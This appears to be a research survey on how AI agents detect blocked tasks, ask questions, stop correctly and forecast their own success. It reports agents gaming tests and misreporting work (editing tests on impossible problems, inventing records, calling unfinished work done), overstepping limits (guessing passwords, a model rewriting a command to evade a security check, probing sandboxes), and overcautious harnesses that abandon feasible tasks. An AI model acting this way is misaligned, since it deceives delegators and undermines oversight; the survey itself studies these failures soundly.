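| Tasks and model | Pass rate with full information | Pass rate when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
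|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 0.58 |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 0.45 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 0.32 |
| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 0.22 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 0.41 |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 0.36 |
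| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 0.33 |

The collapse is partly due to the design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models almost never passed without asking, and an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four about 14% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than that on the database tasks, partly because it had three attempts at each. The drop should be smaller on ordinary tasks, which have fewer gaps or gaps that an agent can fill by guessing.

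Even so, agents overlooked many blockers. On the software tasks, no model in the table found more than 36% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on common engineering practice in those tasks, whereas gaps in a specialized database are easier to recognize.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Trinh and colleagues' longer list of results, found 53% of all blockers and passed 29% of all tasks. It passed 32% of the software tasks, which is clearly better than the models above. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so training can reduce the weakness.

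### How much the description alone reveals

To check that their blockers required exploration, Trinh and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks with the task description and the `ask_human` tool, but no way to look at the tables, run queries or look up business definitions. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

This is close to what happens when a delegator sends an agent a task description and asks it to list the blockers before starting. On tasks like these, the list would leave out about nine blockers in ten, including more than four-fifths of those the same agent could find with access. The list would often be empty. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 11% chance of noticing each, it will miss all four about 63% of the time. An agent that reports no blockers after reading only the description therefore gives the delegator very little reassurance.

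A careful reader would also have trouble telling from the description alone whether a vague phrase like "quick pit stops" blocks the task, because it does so only if nothing in the database or its documentation defines "quick". An agent that can't check must either ask about every vague phrase, which annoys the delegator, or assume that the definitions exist. Recall fell least for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements were often in the description.

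The 11% is probably lower than an agent would achieve on ordinary work, because the researchers chose blockers that don't show at the start. By contrast, GPT-5.5 noticed about three-quarters of FeasiGen's missing tools by reading the tool list. The 11% also comes from one model on one kind of task. That agent didn't have its tools, so it couldn't complete the work, which may have changed how it asked questions.

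With access, the agent could find blockers by inspecting tables and definitions, or by attempting the query and running into trouble. The comparison doesn't separate the two, which is its most important limitation for a delegator. Much of this exploration only reads data, so an agent might find most of the 61% before it commits to an answer. A direct test would give the agent read-only access and ask it for a complete list of blockers before letting it begin.

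Until someone runs that test, a delegator can reasonably ask an agent to list blockers from the task description alone when the likely problems are missing tools or contradictory instructions. If the task depends on files, data or the state of an application, the agent should inspect those first. Even then the list will be incomplete, since Claude Opus 4.6 missed 39% of the blockers with full access.

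### Inspecting and asking before the work

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested a similar procedure in October, with newer models and a simulated client who answers questions. They based 100 software tasks on real freelance jobs from Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files. It can inspect the files and question the client for as long as it chooses, but it can't write code until it ends the conversation. It then builds the software without further help and succeeds only if the software passes every test.

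For two inexpensive models, the researchers compared this procedure with three alternatives.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers at any time, with coding and questions mixed | 26% | 13% |
| Answers before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Agents that asked questions before coding recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements, and they did much better than agents that mixed questions with coding. This is surprising, because the second group could also have asked everything at the start and then asked more later. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised the code. A separate questioning stage may also make agents more thorough, as a weekly planning meeting does for foremen.

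The experiment doesn't show that agents should stop asking questions once they start, because Li and colleagues did not test letting agents raise new problems after a full questioning stage. That would be closer to the Last Planner System. In the real client conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came out in the first quarter of the conversation, so even experienced freelancers learned a substantial part of them later.

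Agents also tended to end the conversation too soon. When they ended it, the nine models that Li and colleagues tested had been told in full only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, although they could work out some of the others from the files. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered working software on 67% of the tasks.

### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it after a fixed fraction of the usual number of steps. The table gives the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a collection of short tasks that use online tools. The missing information was either the goal (what the agent should deliver) or the input (which data it should use).

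| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks take between 6 and 20 steps, so 10% is the first or second step. A question about the goal is therefore worth asking almost immediately, before the agent builds the wrong thing. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps still solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Learning about a blocker late can still help if the agent can revise its work.

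Agents did not ask questions early on their own. In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Anyone who wants an agent to ask questions before it starts should make asking a required step.

Unnecessary questions are a problem too. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the questions whose answers would change the program's behavior. In tests with four coding agents, including one built on GPT-5.5, it achieved the best balance of the methods compared between finding important questions and avoiding needless ones. With this method, the billing agent would ask which currency rate to use, because the answer changes the amounts, but not what to call a temporary file.

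Practitioners can also help choose the questions. For *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), ten experienced software engineers described what they need to know before implementing a change and which omissions most often cause mistakes. A checklist of these items would resemble the constraint form that construction planners fill in for each task.

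When a question isn't worth interrupting the delegator, the agent can state its assumption and let the delegator correct it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks in September. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models more often made assumptions without mentioning them.

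Asking a model about its habits is a poor way to find out which group it belongs to. Across 23 kinds of behavior, the models' descriptions of what they usually do matched their most frequent behavior in only 51% of cases, compared with 33% for random answers. A delegator will learn more by giving the agent a few tasks with known gaps and seeing which gaps it reports.

### A read-only check before the first action

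*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a harness that always inspects the computer before the agent starts. It records the installed applications and their versions, the open windows, and the files on the desktop and in the home directory. The harness is part of openJiuwen, an agent framework from Huawei, and operates ordinary desktop applications.

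A checking agent, which the researchers call the gate, then reads the task. It loads notes on the relevant applications and inspects the files, settings and programs that the task names, using up to 20 model calls. It writes down what it found, what it couldn't confirm, whether the task is feasible, and why. For example, it might report that the photograph the user wants to edit isn't in the named folder.

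The harness ends the task at this point only if the gate classifies it as infeasible and supplies both findings and a reason. Otherwise, the main agent starts work with the gate's notes. If the gate flags the task as possibly infeasible but gives no evidence, the main agent first tries the application's own method once. Requiring findings and a reason makes the harness less likely to end a feasible task over a vague doubt, and the findings give the delegator something to act on.

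The researchers also had to decide what counts as infeasible. A user may ask for a result, such as a smaller image file, or for a specific capability, such as a function in a particular image editor. If the editor lacks that function, the agent should say so rather than write a script that imitates it. Without such a rule, two agents could inspect the same computer and disagree about whether anything blocks the task.

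With Claude Opus 5, the complete system scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a collection of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's agent using the same model. The system includes several other improvements, so this difference doesn't measure the gate's value. A closer test reran 50 tasks, 14 of them infeasible, without the gate, the initial record of the computer or the preloaded notes.

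The complete system had solved all 50 tasks, and the reduced one solved 47. The reduced system still recognized all 14 infeasible tasks, so Claude Opus 5 didn't need the gate to find the blockers on this set. One of the three tasks it failed was to convert a raw photograph in an image editor. When the editor showed an error that it had no loader for the format, the agent declared the task infeasible, although earlier runs had completed it. In the other two, the agent missed a convention that the notes would have supplied, such as what "the current directory" meant.

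The benefit is therefore uncertain. Because the complete system had a perfect score, the reduced one could only match it or do worse, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that results vary by a task or two between runs. But the complete system also wrongly stopped none of the 36 feasible tasks, which is encouraging, though its true false-stop rate could still be as high as about 8%.

Under the evidence rule, the harness checks that the gate has supplied findings and a reason, but not that they are correct, so the gate can still end a feasible task by mistake. The restriction to reading also depends partly on the gate following instructions, because it can run commands and nothing prevents those commands from changing files. A delegator could protect the files by giving the gate an account without write permission, or a copy to work on.

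Passing the gate is not enough to justify a commitment, because Yu and colleagues let a task proceed unless there is evidence against it. A foreman using the Last Planner System promises a task only when there is evidence that its constraints are gone. Proceeding despite doubt makes sense when a failed attempt does little harm. If other work depends on the result, the delegator should first resolve whatever was left unconfirmed at the gate.

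## Do agents stop when they recognise that a task is blocked?

Agents often fail to stop properly even when they recognise a blocker. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Salesforce published a test of GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked terminal tasks. The agent named the true blocker on 54 of them, but there were only 26 on which it also stopped in the prescribed way, gave the right reason and invented nothing.

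An agent may go ahead with a blocked task because it overlooked a missing tool, or because it noticed the gap and carried on regardless. A false continue rate, such as GPT-5.5's 23.5% in FeasiGen, doesn't distinguish between these cases. Better inspection before the start would help only an agent that overlooks blockers.

Chen and colleagues distinguish knowing, acting and holding. Knowing means correctly judging whether the task can be completed, and acting means proceeding or stopping accordingly. Holding means keeping a sound judgment when someone questions it, while still correcting a mistaken one.

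### Feasible tasks and their blocked twins

The researchers started with feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from the retail part of tau2-bench, where the agent serves a shop's customers. Language models proposed ways to block each task, and the researchers checked that the altered task still ran and contained the blocker. They kept the original tasks as controls, so an agent that refused everything would do badly on half the test. Each collection has 96 blocked tasks of three kinds.

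| Kind | Retail example | When the agent can find out | Terminal tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | The customer wants to exchange an item that isn't in the order | From the request or the starting state | 40 | 32 |
| Ambiguous | The agent must modify an item but keep the order cancellable, which the shop's system doesn't allow | From the request | 42 | 32 |
| Trap | The order belongs to a different customer | Only after reading the order and the customer's profile | 14 | 32 |

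When a task contains a trap, the agent is right to begin but should stop once it discovers the problem. In the retail tasks, asking the simulated customer for a preference doesn't remove the blocker, so stopping is the only correct response.

### Scoring the request for eleven records

The request for eleven records can't be met because only five ever existed, so the agent should stop by writing a file named `infeasible.md` that states the reason. Chen and colleagues score each run on four points, labelled M0 to M3. The runs in this table are invented to show how the scoring works.

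| What the agent does | M0: names the blocker | M1: invents nothing | M2: formally abandons the task | M3: gives the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up six records and reports eleven | No | No | No | No |
| Notes that only five existed, then makes up six | Yes | No | No | No |
| Notes that only five existed and delivers those five | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notes that only five existed, but blames a damaged disk when it abandons the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
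| Abandons the task because only five existed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last run meets the strict standard. A relaxed standard that ignores the agent's reason also accepts the run in which the agent blames the disk. Some delegators would be glad to have the five real records, as long as the agent told them the other six never existed.

Both standards also require the agent to write the file itself. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that could check the environment and write the file without the agent, and it produced valid files on 53 of the 64 tasks. That might satisfy a delegator who only wants the work to stop, but such a harness catches only the blockers its designers thought to check for, and it provides no evidence about the agent's judgment.

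### What the gap between 54 and 26 includes

GPT-5.5 may not have knowingly carried on in all 28 tasks. In some, it may have stopped but written the wrong reason, or explained the problem in its final message without creating the file. The test for recognition may also overcount, because it uses fixed rules to look for signs of the blocker in the agent's record. A passing mention might count even if the agent never concluded that the task was impossible. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the 44-point gap as the effect of recognition on action.

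The gap also varied between evaluations. In the evaluation used as the starting point for a search for better harnesses, the agent named the blocker on 43 of the same 64 tasks and met the strict standard on 29, a gap of 14 tasks instead of 28. The gap's exact size is therefore uncertain, but in both evaluations the agent sometimes recognised the blocker and still didn't stop correctly.

### Searching for a harness that makes the agent stop

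Chen and colleagues left the model unchanged and searched for a better harness. In each of eight rounds, one copy of GPT-5.5 attempted the tasks, and another read the results and proposed three revised harnesses with different prompts, checks or stopping rules. The search kept the best harness found so far. One search on each collection rewarded only correct stops on blocked tasks, and another also rewarded completing feasible ones.

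| Tasks used for the search | What the search rewarded | Blocked tasks meeting the strict standard | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Stopping only | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not part of the search |
| Terminal | Stopping and completing | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail | Stopping only | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not part of the search |
| Retail | Stopping and completing | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

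The rise to 93.8% reflects that the agent both recognised blockers more often and acted on them more often. It named the blocker on 62 tasks, up from 43, and met the strict standard on 60, up from 29. In the terminal search that rewarded both outcomes, the successful changes included a rewritten system prompt, a feasibility check before the agent finished, and a guard for the resources the task declared.

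These figures overstate what a delegator should expect on new work. Each harness attempted each task once, and the search kept the one with the highest score, so that score probably reflects luck as well as quality. The chosen harness may also fit those tasks better than new ones. Chen and colleagues tested the retail harnesses on 32 new blocked tasks and their 32 feasible twins.

| Harness | New blocked tasks meeting the strict standard | New feasible tasks completed |
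|---|---|---|
| Initial | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| From the search that rewarded stopping only | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) |
| From the search that rewarded both | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |

Rewarding only stops produced no improvement on new blocked tasks and halved the number of feasible tasks completed, a loss of ten in 32 that is unlikely to be chance alone. The two extra correct stops from the other search could easily be chance. The terminal harnesses were not fully tested on new blocked tasks, so nobody knows whether any of the rise to 93.8% would carry over to them.

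On the new retail tasks, the agent did become much better at telling blocked tasks from feasible ones when asked, but it stopped correctly no more often. Chen and colleagues asked in a separate session for the probability that each task was feasible, without letting the answer affect the work. AUROC rose from 0.63 with the initial harness to 0.86 with the one selected for stopping. This result is stronger evidence of a gap between knowing and acting than the 54 and 26, though the agent may not have made the same judgment while it was working. It also suggests that a delegator should ask for the feasibility judgment separately instead of relying on the agent to act on it.

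### Refusals of feasible work

A test that contains only blocked tasks can't detect false abstentions, in which the agent declines or abandons a feasible task. On the new retail tasks, such a test would have given the initial harness and the one selected for stopping the same score, eight correct stops, and would not have shown the ten lost completions.

Counting refusals would not have revealed the loss either, because the agent didn't formally abandon any of the 32 feasible retail tasks under any of the three harnesses. It failed more of them, so the score has to count completed tasks as well as refusals. Chen and colleagues don't establish why the agent failed more tasks, but it may, for example, have become too cautious to change an order.

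The difference was smaller on 45 feasible terminal tasks that were not used in the search. Averaged over three runs, the harness selected for stopping completed 55.6% of these tasks and wrongly abandoned 4.4% (two tasks), while the harness selected for both outcomes completed 63.7% and wrongly abandoned 0.7%.

How much weight blocked and feasible tasks should each get in an overall score depends on how common blockers are. Suppose one harness stops correctly on 90% of blocked tasks and completes 50% of feasible ones, while a second stops correctly on 50% and completes 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the first scores 70% and the second 60%. If only ten subtasks in a hundred are blocked, the first handles 54 correctly and the second 68. A delegator might still prefer the first if carrying on with a blocked task could do serious damage, such as filling an archive with invented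 invoices.

### Blockers that appear during the work

The agent did worse on traps than on any other kind of blocker. With the harnesses from the searches that rewarded both outcomes, it met the relaxed standard on 4 of 9 terminal traps and 5 of 21 retail traps. On the other kinds, its success rate was between 65% and 97%. On eleven new retail traps, it failed every time with all three harnesses.

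The samples are small, and the scores may be low partly because the agent never noticed some of the blockers. But traps matter especially for commitments, because whoever delegates a task relies on the agent to withdraw its promise when the evidence changes, as Ballard and Tommelein ask of a foreman.

### Does the judgment survive a question?

To test whether the agent would hold to its judgment, Chen and colleagues asked it once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On the retail tasks, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong feasibility judgments and reversed 2.5% of its right ones. At those rates, asking again improves accuracy if more than about 4% of first judgments are wrong. The agent could gather more evidence before answering again, so some corrections may have come from new information.

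The question was less useful on the terminal tasks. When GPT-5.5 had failed to abandon a blocked task, the question never led to a correct stop. Of the runs in which it had abandoned the task, 13% did not meet the strict standard applied after the question, which required the right reason as well as a stop. GPT-5.5 did not necessarily change its mind in those runs, because only a stop was required before the question. On feasible tasks, the question caused new false abstentions in 2 of 86 runs.

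GPT-4o, an older model whose harness came from a separate search, responded differently. About 46% of its failures to stop became correct stops, but in 12 of 86 runs it abandoned feasible tasks that it had not abandoned before. Asking agents to reconsider can therefore make one more accurate and another too quick to give up. Neither result shows what would happen if a delegator who wants the task done kept pressing the agent.

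### Stuck, but submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in more than 3,600 records of failed runs from HiL-Bench, their test of whether agents ask for missing information. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort the failures. One class, which they call alignment failures, covers runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up or submitted work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. The table shows the share of alignment failures on the database tasks that were of this last kind.

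| Model | Without a tool for asking questions | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 22 (18%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 of 25 (20%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |

In the typical Claude case, the agent reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Claude was the only model that explicitly stated this. The others had evidence of failure but may not have concluded that the task was impossible.

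The 45% refers to nine runs. The same model had 97 logic failures under the same conditions, so those nine were fewer than one in ten of Claude's failed runs. The rate barely fell when the agent had a tool for asking questions, which suggests that lacking the tool was not the main reason it submitted empty results. Without the tool, though, submitting an empty result may have been the closest it could come to declining.

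In 33 of its 40 tool-use failures without the question tool, Claude never took the decisive step, usually because it kept exploring until it reached the step limit. A delegator would then have neither a result nor a clear statement of what was missing. GPT-5.4 sometimes acted against the evidence. In one run, it built its query on a column called `economic_resilience` that, according to the documentation, did not exist in the database.

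### Impossible tasks in developers' system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026, includes tests with impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that card, gives the share of tasks on which the model cheated, with and without a prompt telling it not to.

| Test | Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
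|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible tasks in desktop applications | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) shows how such a coding test can work, though Anthropic may have built its own differently. It alters the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests. Every pass therefore counts as cheating. A failing run may be a correct stop, but the agent may also have submitted honest work without mentioning the contradiction.

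The prompt helped Mythos Preview considerably, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the desktop tasks when given it. An instruction that works for one model therefore needs testing on another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes desktop tasks blocked by a login screen for which the agent was given no password. All the production Claude models tried to obtain credentials in every run, for instance by guessing "admin". Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that a small share of the model's training tasks had the same defect and had rewarded guessing credentials. The first result counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many runs ended with the agent reporting the missing password.

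The September card also describes a case from real use at Anthropic. A faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, and the model rewrote a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Another safeguard blocked the attempt. Anthropic saw this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It still lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its automated behaviour tests, because models sometimes respond to such tasks by looking for holes in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

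OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5. This is a related problem, but the finding doesn't come from a test with impossible tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about one in 400 real coding tasks. OpenAI partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task".

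Other rates measured in ordinary work are also low. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, which includes calling unfinished tasks done, in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection of coding transcripts. But most sessions probably contain no blocker, so low overall rates are weak evidence of how agents behave when they meet one. If 2% of sessions were blocked and the agent mishandled half of those, only 1% of all sessions would go wrong, yet the delegator could not rely on the agent to stop.

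## What improves the forecasts without retraining the model?

A delegator can make an agent's forecasts much better calibrated by correcting them against past results. Improving discrimination is harder because it takes information that the forecasts don't contain. The best source of that information so far is a trial run of the same task.

| Method | Calibration | Discrimination | Tested before the work starts? |
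|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the agent its past results | Better for some models, but still overconfident | Little change | Yes |
| Correcting forecasts against past results | Much better | No change | Yes, as a corrected threshold |
| Asking for faults first | Better | Possibly better for two of three models | No |
| Taking the lower of two forecasts | Better | Same or worse | No |
| Trial runs of the same task | Better | Much better | Yes |
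| Records of other tasks | Little evidence | Somewhat better | Yes |
| Reading the model's internal activations | Little evidence | Better on short questions | Only on short questions |

### Showing the agent its record

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model act as a contractor offered nine short Python tasks, one after another. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model could still see earlier contracts and their results, but a declined contract produced no result to learn from.

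The researchers chose tasks that either all or none of the models had solved before, and made half the contracts solvable. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even, while one that chose perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones, so the successful models increased their earnings mainly by declining contracts more often.

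Declining more often pays only if a model can already sort the tasks to some extent. With half the contracts solvable, the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts tasks at random earns nothing, no matter how few it accepts. One that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 15 cents. At the start, the Sonnet models could already distinguish solvable from unsolvable tasks a little, but they accepted too many contracts to profit from it.

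The models' decisions improved more than their stated probabilities. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even though half the contracts were unsolvable. The decisions were still roughly rational given those forecasts. Each model accepted nearly every contract whose forecast probability was above a cut-off and declined nearly every one below it, though the cut-off could shift with the model's winnings.

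The cut-offs were higher than the 50% that equal stakes would justify, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. If a model's cut-off is 80%, lowering its forecast from 85% to 75% makes it refuse the task, even if the true chance of success is 50% and the forecast is still too high. A delegator who shows an agent its record should therefore pay more attention to whether the agent accepts a task than to the percentage it states.

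The record may not have been enough without the advice in the prompt, which told the models to decline unless they were confident and to treat an accepted task that failed as a sign of overconfidence. The models had the same advice for the first contract, so the record did make a difference, but it might make less of one by itself. Advice alone doesn't solve the problem either. Barkan and colleagues told agents in an experiment on longer software tasks that they were being judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on success at the task, and the agents were still overconfident.

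### Correcting the number from outside

Recalibration replaces each forecast with the agent's actual success rate on past tasks for which it gave similar forecasts. Suppose a delegator has records of 100 subtasks, and the agent gave one of three forecasts for each.

| Agent's forecast | Subtasks | Completed | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

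The agent's average forecast was 76%, but it completed only 36% of the tasks. On these records, the correction reduces the calibration error from 0.40 to zero and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Always forecasting the average success rate of 36% would score 0.23, so the corrected forecasts are slightly better.

The correction can change which tasks the delegator hands over. In the billing example, the payment switch needs a 75% chance of success. Without the correction, the delegator would hand that task over whenever the agent said 90%, but this agent's corrected forecasts would never be high enough.

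The correction leaves AUROC at 0.68 because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts. If the agent gives 90% to a task it will fail and 70% to one it will complete, the corrected forecasts are 50% and 30%, so the task it will fail still has the higher forecast. The delegator can change the order only by adding information, for example by correcting database tasks and report tasks separately.

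A correction also needs enough records. With 25 successes in 50 subtasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. A new model or harness may make the old correction wrong.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut applied the same idea to contract work in a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* GPT-4.1's unadjusted forecasts led it to accept every contract, and it failed on half of them. Choosing the acceptance threshold from actual results raised its expected profit from zero to about 10 cents per contract, out of a possible 50. GPT-4.1 did not make use of its record in the other experiment, but a delegator could use that record to set the threshold for it. The 10-cent figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same tasks they used to measure the profit. The models they tested also beat simple rules, such as accepting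 everything, only when the share of solvable tasks was neither too high nor too low.

Kaddour and colleagues used a method called Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to past forecasts and outcomes:

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × original forecast + b))

The numbers a and b come from the records, and the order stays the same as long as a is positive. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this method reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 on judgments of finished work. It can also correct forecasts made before the work starts.

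Despite the 0.01, the adjusted judgments are little help in choosing between tasks. The original judgments had an AUROC of only 0.58, so well-calibrated versions of them must mostly lie close to the agent's overall success rate of 35%.

### Asking for faults first

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial prompt, which instructs a reviewing agent to look for bugs in a finished change before estimating the chance that it is correct. In one case, the agents reviewed a change that added a field to a library catalogue's search and later failed. The agent with the ordinary prompt found the change consistent with the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent with the adversarial prompt gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

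The prompt lowered all three models' estimates, which had been far too high, and so improved calibration. The researchers compared how far the estimates fell for correct and faulty changes to find out whether the prompt also helped the models tell the two apart.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Drop on correct changes | Drop on faulty changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
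| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2 Codex lowered all its estimates by about the same amount. Platt scaling makes it much better calibrated with almost no extra work. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on faulty changes, which suggests that looking for bugs helped them find some. But the difference could be due to chance for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

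Fault-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones, because the agents took nearly twice as many steps. The extra expense may be worthwhile for Claude if the improvement in AUROC is real, but a delegator who only wants better calibration would do better to correct the predicted probabilities instead.

Kaddour and colleagues tested the prompt only on finished work, so its effect on forecasts made before the work starts is unknown. At that point, the agent has no code change to inspect for bugs. It could instead list reasons why the task might fail, but it might produce plausible reasons for every task, including the ones it would complete. A useful test would measure whether listing reasons lowers the forecasts more for tasks the agent later fails than for tasks it completes.

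### Combining several forecasts

Taking the lower of two forecasts is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of each model's forecast from before the work and its forecast from an ordinary review afterwards. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.77 to 0.65 for Gemini and from 0.38 to 0.31 for Claude, compared with using the earlier forecast alone.

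Some improvement was almost automatic, because taking the lower of the two estimates can never raise a forecast. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.62 to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.64 to 0.54 for Claude, and stayed at 0.53 for Gemini. Taking the higher estimate gave GPT-5.2 Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, but made its calibration worse. A delegator with enough records to correct the estimates should therefore choose a combination for its AUROC, though with 100 tasks these differences may be due to chance. Since one of the two estimates was made after the work, the experiment doesn't show whether combining two early forecasts would help.

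Averaging forecasts from different models removes some of the random variation but not the errors they share. The three models' forecasts of their chance of success averaged 78% before they started, but their success rates averaged 28%.

Agreement between the models is also poor evidence of success. The three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. That is lower than any one model's success rate, possibly because a shared prediction of success counted as right only when all three models succeeded. Agreement was more informative in the fault-finding reviews after the work, where the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but still only 38% of those agreements were right.

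### Trial runs of the same task

An agent's result on one attempt can be a good predictor of its result on the next. *Unsatz* (2026), a November test of scientific discovery, ran DeepSeek and Gemini agents three times on each of 80 artificial worlds. When an agent's first run on a world succeeded, 49 of 70 further runs succeeded (70%), compared with 16 of 250 (6%) when the first run failed. Using the first result as the forecast gives an AUROC of about 0.84, calculated from these counts.

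Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026). They analyzed 6,727 runs by 17 models, with about three runs per model on each task, and forecast each run from the same model's other runs on that task. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.89. Their Brier score was 0.10, compared with about 0.24 for always forecasting the overall success rate.

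A forecast made before the start can't identify which attempts at a task will fail, but its AUROC can still be high. In the paper's example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Forecasting 90% for every attempt at the first and 10% for every attempt at the second gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, every attempt has the same forecast, so the AUROC is 0.5. Such forecasts are still good enough for deciding which tasks to hand over.

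Trial runs are most useful for repeated work, such as rebuilding the same report every month. If the delegator needs only one copy of the old invoices and the trial produces a good one, the task is already done and no forecast is needed. An agent could also rehearse a risky task, such as the payment switch, on a copy of the system, but this would miss any blocker that exists only in the live system, such as a missing permission.

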